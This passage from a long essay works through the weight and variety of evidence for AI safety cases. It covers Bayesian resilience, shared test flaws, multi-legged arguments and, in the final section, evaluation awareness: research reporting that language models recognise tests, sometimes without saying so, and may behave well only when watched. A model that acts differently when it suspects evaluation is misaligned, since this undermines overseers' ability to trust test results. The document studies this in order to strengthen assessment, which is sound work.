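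Stigler accuses Popper of attacking a "straw Bayesian". This is a little unfair, because Popper's own solution starts as a Bayesian's does, by taking the report to support the statement that the penny's chance of heads is one half, not the statement that the next toss will land heads. The Bayesian expresses this support as a probability, which Popper refused to do. Popper was right that the probability of heads on the next toss doesn't show how much evidence there is, but wrong to think that other probabilities couldn't show it.

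In the 1970s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure he called resilience. He takes a set of statements that might be true or false, finds the most that learning any combination of them would change a probability, and subtracts that change from 1. For the unknown penny with a uniform prior, observing one toss changes the probability of heads on the next from one half to either two thirds or one third, so that probability's resilience to one toss is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. After the million tosses, another toss changes the probability by less than one part in a million, so its resilience is almost exactly 1.

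The philosopher James Joyce separates three properties of evidence in "How Probabilities Reflect Evidence" (2005). The balance of the evidence is how far it favours a claim, its weight is how much of it there is, and its specificity is how sharply it distinguishes the claim from the alternatives. He argues that probabilities reflect all three in different ways. An assessor's confidence in the claim reflects the balance. More weight usually concentrates her beliefs around one value of the underlying chance, which makes her confidence more stable when she learns more.

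### Two failure rates of one in a thousand

Suppose the company in the running example also wants to know how often its monitor fails to raise an alarm. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a common way to describe an assessor's beliefs about a failure rate. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is also the probability of failure on the next demand. Each new failure adds 1 to *a* and each success adds 1 to *b*. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

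Suppose an assessor starts from a uniform prior over a monitor's probability of failure per demand. After 998 demands without a failure, her distribution is Beta(1, 999). After 9,998 demands with nine failures, it would be Beta(10, 9990). Both distributions have a mean of exactly 0.001. A failure on the next demand would about double the first mean, to 2/1001 (about 0.0020), but would raise the second by only about a tenth, to 11/10001 (about 0.0011).

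| | Short record: Beta(1, 999) | Long record: Beta(10, 9990) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on the next demand | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The same, after one new failure | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| Confidence that the rate is below one in 500 | 86% | 99.5% |
| Probability of no failure in the next 1,000 demands | 50% | 39% |
| Probability of five or more failures in the next 1,000 | 3% | 0.6% |

An assessor who reports only the mean leaves out a lot of the information in her own probabilities. The figures for the next 1,000 demands, like the probability of two heads in Savage's example, depend on the whole distribution.

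Less evidence is not always a reason for pessimism. The monitor with the short record has a better chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure, because its record leaves open the possibility that it is almost perfect. The record also leaves open the possibility that its failure rate is several times higher than one in a thousand, so five failures are more likely too. If a single failure would be a disaster, the company should prefer a monitor with the short record. If it can absorb one or two failures but not five, it should prefer one with the long record. This comparison depends on the uniform prior, and an assessor who thought near-perfect monitors were very rare would be less impressed by 998 clean demands.

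### When one result drops out

Suppose the assessor finds that one of her results is void and has to discard it. If it is the inspection, she has no evidence left and returns to 50%. If it is one of the ten tests, the other nine still give a likelihood ratio of 1.6⁹, or about 69, and she is 98.6% confident. Even if she discarded five of the ten, she would still be 91% confident.

With ten results, something is also more likely to go wrong. If each has an independent 5% chance of being invalid, she has a 40% chance of having to withdraw at least one test, compared with 5% for the inspection. But withdrawing one test would lower her probability by half a percentage point, far less than the 49 points she would lose by withdrawing the inspection.

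This advantage protects her only against the loss of old evidence. Suppose instead that every result is sound, but the model then fails a new test of the same weak kind, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4. If she had relied on the inspection, her odds fall from 100 to 40, and her confidence to 97.6%. If she had relied on the ten tests, her odds fall from 110 to 44, and her confidence to 97.8%. The failure lowers her confidence by almost the same amount in either case, because Bayes' rule multiplies her present odds by 0.4 however she arrived at them. The monitor was different because she was estimating an unknown rate, and a long record leaves less uncertainty about the rate. In the running example, she is choosing between two hypotheses whose pass rates she already knows.

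The advantage also disappears if a fault that voids one test voids them all. Suppose an engineer finds that the model recognised the fourth test because of a phrase in its instructions. If the phrase occurs only there, the assessor keeps nine results. If all ten tests came from one template that contains the phrase, she has to withdraw all ten and is back at 50%, where she would be without the inspection. The 98.6% figure is valid only if a fault in one test doesn't affect the other nine.

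Skyrms's definition makes this dependence explicit by treating resilience as relative to a chosen set of statements. The assessor's confidence in the model is very resilient to "the fourth test is void" but not at all resilient to "the template is faulty". An assessor who says that ten results make a safety case robust should therefore specify which discoveries it is robust to.

### Deciding now or looking further

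Keynes could not think of a clear example in which the amount of evidence should affect a decision separately from the probability. He accepted that people should use all the information they have, and often gather more, but saw no principle for deciding when to stop gathering it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer later asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its own evidence.

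Good answered in a three-page note of 1967, with a theorem that Savage had already proved in his own decision theory. Evidence that costs nothing never lowers the expected value of a decision, and it raises it if some possible result would change what the decision-maker does. In symbols, with *e* for the possible results, *a* for the available actions and *U* for expected value:

Σ P(*e*) × maxₐ *U*(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(*e*) × *U*(*a* | *e*)

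On the left, she sees the result and then picks the best action for it. On the right, she picks one action in advance and keeps to it whatever the result. The left side can't be smaller, because she can always ignore the result.

Suppose the company gains 1 unit from using a trustworthy model, loses 50 from using an untrustworthy one, and gains nothing if it doesn't use the model. After the clean inspection, the odds are 100 to 1 that the model is trustworthy, so using it is worth about 0.50 on average. The assessor can then run one of the weak tests for free. If the model passes, she will approve it. If it fails, the odds drop to 40 to 1, below the 50 to 1 needed to justify using it, so she will reject it. Having the test raises the average to about 0.54. If the company would lose only 30 units from using an untrustworthy model, she would approve the model even after a failure, and the test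 would be worth nothing.

The theorem applies only when the test is free, meaning that it takes no time or money and running it does not change the model. The assessor must also update by Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form requires her to be certain of the result. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to uncertain evidence, such as a blurred log that probably shows a pass. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false. They instead advise making one's action depend on the answer to a question, and gathering evidence only when that is a way of doing so. In the example with a loss of 50 units, their advice leads to the same choice as the theorem, because approval then depends on the test result.

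On Good's account, the amount of evidence matters only for deciding whether to seek more. Suppose the company will use its monitor if the probability of failure on the next demand is below 0.0015. It would use the monitor today on either record. A failure on one further trial would raise the probability on the short record to 0.0020 and reverse the decision, but it would not reverse the decision on the long record. One more trial therefore has value only to a company with the short record. If no further trial is possible and only the next demand matters, the two companies should make the same decision.

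### The case for a minimum

Courts face a similar question and don't settle it by probability alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with a thousand spectators, of whom only 499 paid. If the organiser sues a spectator picked at random, the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet few people think the organiser should win.

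Dale Nance, a legal scholar, argues in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) that a burden of proof has two parts. The evidence must favour one side strongly enough, and there must be enough of it, in Keynes's sense, for the court to decide at all. He proposes that judges enforce the second requirement through the burden of producing evidence. How much is enough depends on what the parties could reasonably have supplied. If the organiser could have called the ticket seller as a witness but did not, the court can refuse to decide in his favour based on the head count.

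A regulator could treat a developer in the same way. Suppose the developer submits the clean inspection and claims 99% confidence, but has not run a deception test that would have taken an afternoon. Someone who follows Good can explain part of the regulator's unease without a separate rule, because such a quick test might have changed the decision. The omission may also be evidence of a problem. If developers who expect a failure are more likely to skip the test, 99% was too high even before anyone ran it.

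Nance's approach adds a reason for requiring a fixed minimum of tests, one that concerns institutions more than belief. The developer decides which tests to run, and the regulator has to decide based on what she receives. If she accepts any file that reaches 99%, a developer who has reached 99% has no reason to look for unfavorable evidence. A fixed minimum gives the developer a reason to look, even where a particular omission was innocent. However, the rule will sometimes hold up a safe system whose developer has nothing further to learn from the required tests. It is also hard to justify where nobody could obtain more evidence. Cohen designed his rodeo example to be such a case, since nobody issued tickets and no witness could testify. A judge who rejects the claim there needs a reason other than the prospect of better evidence.

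### What to measure it in

Setting a minimum amount of evidence requires a way to measure it, and there is no agreed one. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*, acknowledges this and defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure the amount of evidence by the precision of the probability it supports. Someone who knows nothing about Popper's penny would give a wide range for the chance of heads, and a report of a million tosses would narrow it. Peden answers the paradox by pointing out that the range changes even though its midpoint may not.

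Relevant evidence can also widen a range. A company might have a precise estimate of its monitor's failure rate and then learn that the supplier has replaced the software. Its estimate should then become less precise, even though the company knows more.

As a measure, concentration has the same defect. When the monitor with the short record fails for the first time, the standard deviation of the assessor's beliefs about its failure rate rises from 0.0010 to 0.0014, even though she has one more observation. Resilience depends on which possible discoveries she considers and on the scale used to measure change. In Skyrms's units, the resilience of the two failure estimates to one more demand is 0.9990 and 0.9999. These values look almost identical, even though a failure would double one of the estimates. Counting results is simpler, but it gives ten copies of a test ten times the credit of the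 original. Popper would have counted only reports of sincere attempts to prove the claim false, but he admitted that nobody can formalize sincerity.

A regulator can still set a minimum amount of evidence when the evidence is all of one kind. She can require 4,602 failure-free demands, for instance, because one demand is much like another. For mixed evidence, she can publish a list of required tests. Keynes's rule for comparing amounts of evidence is enough here, because a file with every result on the list and one more relevant result contains more evidence than a file with only the listed results. But if the list only asks for ten deception tests, a developer can satisfy it with ten from a single template.

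## Whether varied evidence supports a claim more than repeated evidence

To prevent this, a regulator could require the ten tests to differ from one another. She would be relying on what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied results support a claim more strongly than similar ones do. *Mechanisms, Drug Safety and Varied Evidence* (Landes, 2016) lists Carl Hempel, Paul Horwich and John Earman among the thesis's prominent supporters.

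"Other things being equal" means that the assessor starts with the same confidence in both cases and that each result is equally strong on its own. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, adopt this reading and distinguish two kinds of variety. Results have varied sources if most of the reasons one result might mislead do not apply to the others, for instance when five teams use different methods to check whether a model sabotages code. Results have varied targets if they concern different things that one would expect to see if the claim were true, for instance when one team checks for sabotage, false reports and hidden files. Ten tests built from one template may have neither kind of variety.

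### Why variety should help

Horwich argues in *Probability and Evidence* (1982) that varied results rule out more of the plausible alternatives to a claim. Suppose the assessor suspects that the model is honest when it writes code but not when it handles money. Such a model would pass ten coding tests as easily as one that is honest in both, so ten passes would not help rule it out, whereas passes on five coding tests and five accounting tests could. On this view, variety helps only where it distinguishes the claim from an alternative that the assessor takes seriously. Translating a test into ten languages adds little if nobody thinks that the model's honesty depends on the language.

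Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) argues that repeating a test makes its result easier to predict, and so less informative. If a trustworthy model is certain to pass a test, then by Bayes' rule the assessor's confidence after a pass is her earlier confidence divided by the probability she had given to a pass. Suppose she is 80% confident that the model is trustworthy. After many coding tests, she gives the model a 98% chance of passing the next one, and a pass raises her confidence only to 81.6%. If she gives it a 90% chance of passing an unfamiliar test, a pass on that test raises her confidence to 88.9%.

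Branden Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001) connects the question of varied evidence to independence. On his account, two results are independent evidence for a claim if each supports it as strongly after the assessor learns the other as before. Results that are conditionally independent given the claim's truth or falsity always meet this condition if the assessor measures support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as Good did.

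### One instrument or two

These arguments leave out an assessor's doubt about whether her instruments are reliable. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) included that doubt in the calculation and found exceptions to the thesis.

In their model, an instrument reports whether some testable consequence of the claim holds. The instrument is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives a favourable report with probability *a* whether or not the consequence holds. The assessor does not know whether her instrument is reliable.

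Suppose that the consequence holds exactly when the claim is true, that she starts out 50% confident in the claim, and that *r* and *a* are both 20%. If the claim is true, the probability of a favourable report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. If it is false, only a randomizer can give a favourable report, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, so a favourable report raises her confidence to 69.2%.

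If she gets a second favourable report from a separate instrument, the ratios multiply to 5.06 and her confidence rises to 83.5%. If it comes from the same instrument, two favourable reports have a probability of 23.2% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04) if the claim is true and 3.2% if it is false. The ratio is then 7.25 and her confidence rises to 87.9%, so in this case using the same instrument again supports the claim more than using a separate one.

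This is because she learns about the instrument as well as the claim. A randomizer of this sort gives two favourable reports in a row only 4% of the time, so two from the same instrument are good evidence that it works, and her confidence in its reliability rises from 20% to 76%. With two separate instruments, her confidence in each reaches only 46%.

In general, the likelihood ratio of two favourable reports is:

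one instrument: 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*²)

two instruments: (1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*))²

Multiplying out shows that two instruments do better exactly when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than one half. This product is the probability that an instrument is unreliable and reports unfavourably, which in the example is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. So the exception arises only when the instruments probably don't work and mostly raise false alarms when they don't. If *r* and *a* are both 50%, two instruments do better, by 90% to 83.3%.

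This result depends on treating an unreliable instrument as a randomizer. Claveau and Grenier find this assumption strange, because under it the two reports share the instrument's unreliability but not the direction of its error. A faulty thermometer that reads too high once will usually do so again. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, therefore models unreliable sources as systematically biased. With the same numbers, an unreliable instrument now has a 20% chance of always reporting favourably and an 80% chance of always reporting unfavourably. A second report from it must agree with the first, so it adds nothing.

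| Favourable reports | Confidence if an unreliable instrument reports at random | Confidence if it always reports the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Two from the same instrument | 87.9% | 69.2% |
| Two from separate instruments | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Which column applies depends on how the instrument goes wrong. If a developer uses a language model to grade transcripts, and a bad grader would score them almost at random, consistent grades are some evidence that the grader is good. If the danger is that the tested model recognises the template, the error goes in the same direction every time, so Claveau's assumption fits better.

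### Varied targets and degrees of independence

With Claveau's change, the thesis holds for varied sources but not for varied targets. Bovens and Hartmann had already found that a favourable report about a second consequence can lower confidence when it comes from the same instrument as the first. Claveau and Grenier show that this can also happen with biased sources, even ones that are probably reliable.

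The following case uses one of their sets of numbers. A trustworthy model admits a hidden mistake a third of the time, and an untrustworthy one does so 1% of the time. A grader reports whether the model admitted the mistake. The grader is 75% likely to be reliable, and if it is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that it always reports favourably. After one favourable report, the assessor's confidence that the model is trustworthy rises from 50% to 79%. If the grader reads the same transcript again, it must give the same report, so her confidence stays at 79%. If it instead reads a transcript about a different mistake and again reports favourably, her confidence falls to 67%.

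The second transcript weakens the claim because even a trustworthy model admits both mistakes only about one time in nine. Two favourable reports are more likely if the grader is biased. The probability of that bias rose from 8% to 39% after one report and to 67% after two.

For reports from a single source, a second target does better than the same target again exactly when:

*rpq* + *a*(1 − *r*)(*p* + *q* − 1) > 0

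Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the consequence if the claim is true and if it is false, and *a* is now the chance that an unreliable source has a favourable bias. The expression can be negative only if *p* + *q* is below 1, which means that the consequence is more likely to be absent when the claim is false than present when the claim is true. Claveau and Grenier note that such consequences are common, for example in medical screening. They find the reversal in 28% of the possible combinations of values when the reports share a source and in 18% when the sources are independent. These percentages weight every combination equally, so they don't measure how often an assessor would meet the problem. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

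Sources can also be partly independent, as when two teams use different equipment but make the same background assumptions. In Claveau's model, making sources slightly more independent can reduce the support they give, but only when each is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traces these counterexamples to the way Claveau measures partial independence and proposes another measure under which they disappear.

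Claveau's measure can indeed produce negative probabilities. Each source can be reliable, favourably biased or unfavourably biased, and a formula gives the probability of each pair of states. For two sources that are halfway to independence, each 60% likely to be reliable and 0.5% likely to have a favourable bias, the formula gives a probability of about −0.3% that one is reliable and the other favourably biased. The counterexamples occur at other values, so this flaw alone does not refute them, but it is a reason to prefer a different measure. In *Variety of Evidence* (2018), Landes measures variety by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and finds that the thesis holds in many of his models but fails in some.

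Bovens and Hartmann describe another way in which evidence can be too closely related, and it matters for safety cases because developers often appeal to a theory of the model to argue that a test works. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a model is trustworthy and 55% confident that a test works. If the test doesn't work, the model has a 40% chance of passing anyway. A pass would raise her confidence in the model to 80.2%. An expert then tells her that the model is probably too weak to plan sabotage or to recognise a test. She stays 50% confident in the model, but now thinks the test is 80% likely to work if the model is trustworthy and 40% likely if it is not. Her overall confidence in the test has risen to 60%, yet a pass would now raise her confidence in the model to only 78.6%. This is because the theory made her trust the test more if the model is harmless but less if it is dangerous,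 which is the case she needs the test for. Bovens and Hartmann find that when the theory of the instrument is independent of the claim, more confidence in the instrument always makes a favourable report more convincing.

### One flaw in each test, or one flaw in all ten

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, notes that one result with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰ is mathematically equivalent to ten independent results with a ratio of 10 each. The running example makes a similar comparison, and its outcome depends on whether the weaker results are independent.

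Suppose again that a test has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes every model pass. If each of the ten tests has its own flaw, independent of the others, ten passes leave the assessor 98.7% confident in the model. Now suppose instead that all ten come from one template, so that there is a 5% chance that all ten are flawed and a 95% chance that none is. A trustworthy model passes all ten with probability:

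0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ = 15.2%

An untrustworthy model does so with probability:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5¹⁰ = 5.1%

The likelihood ratio is about 3, and her confidence is 74.9%. After the single strong result, her confidence is 94.4%, with the same 5% doubt about its method.

A 5% chance that the tests are flawed limits any likelihood ratio to 20, but the ratio here is only 3. It is this low because even a trustworthy model should fail two tests in ten. Without a flaw, a trustworthy model would pass all ten only 11% of the time, and an untrustworthy model almost never would. With a flaw, either model would always pass all ten. Ten passes therefore raise the probability of a flaw from 5% to 49%. If there is a flaw, the tests provide no evidence, and her confidence that the model is trustworthy returns to 50%. If there isn't, her confidence is 99.1%. Averaging these two figures, with almost equal weights,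 gives her 74.9%.

Extra passes make matters worse after a certain point:

| Passes in a row | Confidence if each test has its own flaw | Confidence if all share one flaw | Probability of the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 60.7% | 7% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 76.1% | 14% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 82.2% | 27% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 74.9% | 49% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 54.9% | 90% |

If the tests might share a flaw, her confidence peaks after six passes. A condition from Wolpert and Kinney's *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) explains the peak. They ask why mathematicians trust a theorem more when several lines of proof lead to it, given that people make mistakes in proofs. Another line of proof makes the theorem more probable as long as, given the earlier lines, it is more likely to turn up if the theorem is true than if it is false. The seventh pass doesn't meet this condition. After passing six tests,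 a trustworthy model has an 83% chance of passing the seventh, while an untrustworthy model has an 89% chance, because it is very unlikely to have passed six tests unless they were flawed.

She would be more confident if one or two of the ten tests had failed, because the flaw makes every test pass and a single failure therefore rules it out. Nine passes and one failure leave her 96.5% confident, and eight passes and two failures leave her 87% confident, compared with 74.9% for ten passes. However, a regulator should not reward developers for producing a failure. A failure shows her that the tests can detect something, and she can learn this more safely by running them on a model that someone has trained to deceive.

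Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) study this effect in *Too good to be true*, using a police line-up as one example. Witnesses often misidentify strangers, so it is surprising when a long series of them all pick the same suspect, even if he is guilty. If something about the line-up has a small chance of steering witnesses towards him, each identification beyond a certain number lowers the probability that he is guilty. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit him.

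Gunn and colleagues also consider the test that cryptographers use to check whether a large number is prime. The test is partly random, so a computer repeats it many times to make a mistake extremely unlikely. The researchers calculate that an estimate ignoring a small chance of systemic failure can understate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰. Here repetition stops helping but does no harm, because a prime number passes every time, so a long run of passes is unsurprising.

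The running example gives a similar result if the trustworthy model passes every test and an untrustworthy model passes each with probability 62.5%. The likelihood ratio of one pass is still 1.6. If there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share the flaw, a trustworthy model is certain to pass all ten, and an untrustworthy one passes them with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.625¹⁰, or 5.9%. The likelihood ratio of ten passes is then 17, and her confidence is 94.5%, about the same as after the inspection. The ten passes raise the probability of the flaw only from 5% to 9%.

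A shared flaw limits how strong the whole set of tests can be as evidence, just as doubt about the inspection limits how much the inspection can show. It also makes an unusually good record a sign of trouble, but only if trustworthy models sometimes fail. A developer who reports ten passes out of ten should therefore also report how often a model known to be sound passes the same tests. The likelihood ratio of a single pass doesn't show this, since it is 1.6 in both versions.

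The assessor doesn't need ten unrelated tests to avoid most of the confidence lost to a shared flaw. In the original version, where a trustworthy model passes 80% of the time, suppose five tests come from one template and five from another, and each template has an independent 5% chance of the flaw. Five passes from one template have a ratio of 4.5, so all ten have a ratio of about 21, and her confidence is 95.4%. With five templates of two tests each, it is 98.4%. Going from one template to two raises her confidence by about 20 percentage points, and going from two to ten adds only three more.

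A single strong result also gains more from varied evidence than from repetition. A second clean run of the same inspection raises her confidence from 94.4% to 95.2%. Passing a weak deception test instead, one whose flaw is independent of the inspection's, raises it to 96.3%, even though a working inspection is far more discriminating than the test.

### Two legs and their assumptions

Safety engineers studied the same problem as "multi-legged arguments". Standards had recommended these arguments for years when Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) noted in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* that no formal theory supported the practice. They treat each leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain level of confidence. In a leg based on testing, one assumption is that the tests represent real use.

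Suppose a testing leg gives 90% confidence if its assumptions hold, and the assessor is 90% sure that they do. If she pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions fail, the leg gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. More tests can raise the first number but not the second. Now she adds another testing leg with different assumptions and the same numbers. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume, again pessimistically, that two sound legs are no better than one. Her confidence is then 90% multiplied by the probability that at least one leg's assumptions hold:

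| Probability that the assumptions of both legs fail | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |

When the assumptions always fail together, the extra leg adds no confidence. At the other extreme, it nearly removes the doubt about assumptions, leaving the 10% doubt that comes from the tests themselves. If two sound legs made the claim certain, which Bloomfield and Littlewood consider probably too optimistic, confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions.

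A second leg of a different kind can raise confidence more. Suppose it is a proof that the software has no faults, which makes the claim certain if the specification is right. If the assessor is 90% sure that the specification is right, the proof alone gives 90% confidence in the claim. The proof and testing legs together give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind each leg of an argument would be independent. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real use, they would have reason to doubt their understanding of the whole system, and so the specification too. A large and diverse community does not guarantee independent errors either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.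 Engineers might deliberately choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that this would mean assuming less in each leg, and therefore collecting more evidence to reach the same confidence.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of an argument with a testing leg and a verification leg. The claim is that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. In the testing leg, the system handles 4,602 demands and an oracle reports no failures. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the system meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright assume that a defective oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification. An expert's beliefs about the oracle may depend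 on her beliefs about the specification.

That dependence can change the remaining doubt by a factor of more than 400. In one setting, the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and the verification never passes an imperfect system if the specification is right. If she is sure that the oracle would be sound even if the specification were wrong, both legs together leave a doubt of 0.00022. If she is sure that a wrong specification would mean a defective oracle too, they leave a doubt of 0.098.

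In a more favourable setting, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts would be wrong even for independent legs, because it counts the expert's initial confidence twice. Her doubt was only about 0.20 before she saw any evidence. An engineer used to duplicated safeguards might make this mistake and expect a doubt of 0.0144. If the legs were conditionally independent, Bayes' rule would leave about 0.073.

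The legs did better than that because of an oddity in the inputs. Littlewood and Wright describe the association between a correct specification and a correct oracle as positive here, but the probabilities they print make it negative. The oracle is 71% likely to be sound if the specification is wrong and only 38% likely if it is right. One would expect the opposite when engineers derive one from the other. With the sign reversed and everything else unchanged, their formula leaves a doubt of 0.091, so the extra leg removes roughly a quarter of the doubt rather than nearly two-thirds. In another of their examples, where the association is positive, adding verification to testing gives a similarly modest gain, reducing the doubt from 0.074 to 0.062.

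Their most surprising example has only a testing leg. An expert starts 99.6% confident in the claim. She then learns that the system has handled 17,921 demands without a reported failure, and her confidence falls to 66.8%.

Her beliefs about the failure rate explain the fall. If the specification is right, she expects the system to fail about four times in 10,000 demands. That rate is low enough to satisfy the claim, but it should produce about seven failures in 17,921 demands. The chance of seeing none is about 0.7% with a sound oracle, while a defective oracle would always report none. Her probability that the oracle is defective therefore rises from 0.6% to 47%. She also believes that when the oracle is defective, the specification is usually wrong too, and that a system built to a wrong specification would fail about a third of the time.

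As with ten passes out of ten, the record is better than even a good system should produce, so a fault in the test becomes the better explanation. This cannot happen if the claim is that the system never fails, because a perfect system is certain to produce a clean record. Littlewood and Wright prove that failure-free testing never lowers confidence in such a claim.

Adding a proof to test results can also lower confidence. In another example, an expert starts out 80.0% confident. A successful verification alone would raise her confidence to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but with both she is only 96.7% confident. She had thought that a system built to a correct specification had less than a 1% chance of passing the verification, because it would almost certainly contain some small fault. When the system passes, her probability that the specification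 is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.

Littlewood and Wright's examples show that adding a second favourable leg to an argument can leave an expert less confident in a claim than the first leg alone would. They had initially expected legs to behave like duplicated safeguards. A protection system in which either of two channels can shut down the plant is always at least as reliable as the better channel.

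They found the strangest cases by searching numerically for beliefs that would produce them, and concede that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that a specification is correct. Their pessimistic assumption that a defective oracle misses every failure may also exaggerate the effect. They say their results leave open whether experts assessing real systems would ever hold such beliefs.

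## Errors that AI safety results have in common

The 5% chance of a shared flaw in the running example is made up, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a real safety case. But researchers have measured two likely causes of shared flaws. Models often recognise when they are being tested, and models that grade other models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

### Models that recognise tests

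An untrustworthy model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, no matter who wrote them or what they test for. Ten tests from ten different templates could therefore share a flaw, just as ten tests from one template can.

The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that mentions of evaluation in this reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026). These percentages aren't comparable across companies, because they tested different models in different ways.

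Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also describe models that notice they are being evaluated. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better behaviour than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also significantly more written mentions of evaluation than in earlier models, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned evaluation too often for the tests to be reliable.

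Counting written mentions of evaluation misses the cases in which a model recognises a test without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, compares the model's text with signs of awareness in its internal activity. The internal signs appeared without a written mention in 6.5% of turns and with one in 0.3%. A written mention appeared without the internal signs in 0.8% of turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. Someone who read only the text would have found about one in 23 of the turns with clear internal signs. Anthropic considered the overall rate, about 29% of transcripts, low enough to believe, together with its other evidence, that it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well.

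Heidari and colleagues made a similar comparison in six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine. They built a detector from sixteen pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other to an AI evaluator. In each model's best layer, the detector distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. The researchers then collected 3,000 answers to honesty benchmark questions from each model and had another model grade them for signs that the answering model was aware of being evaluated. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The detector's score for a question hardly predicted whether the answer would mention evaluation. The correlation never reached 0.19, and in four of the six models it peaked below that of a random detector.

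This doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests without mentioning it, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, and the detector may have responded partly to those differences. A real connection would also be hard to find with so few written mentions.

Li and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the twelve models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

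These scores depend on how researchers measure them. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The wording of a question also changed GPT-5.4's answers about the same transcripts. It hardly ever judged certain realistic tasks to be tests when asked about their motivation, but nearly always did when asked where they came from. Models also mistook real use for tests. In a separate experiment, six models read real coding sessions and answered "evaluation" 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the AI's side, 53% when a GPT model had, and 60% when a Gemini model had.

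Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A high score also doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests. If it suspects a test everywhere, it may also behave well in real use, at least while it remains suspicious.

Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 to see how its behaviour would change. According to passages thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, but its results on other evaluations changed little. This is some evidence that most of the model's good results did not depend on recognising the tests. However, the suppression reduced written mentions of being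 tested more than unspoken awareness, so much of that awareness may have continued to affect the results. Anthropic also suggests that the model may use suspicion of a test to recognise misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

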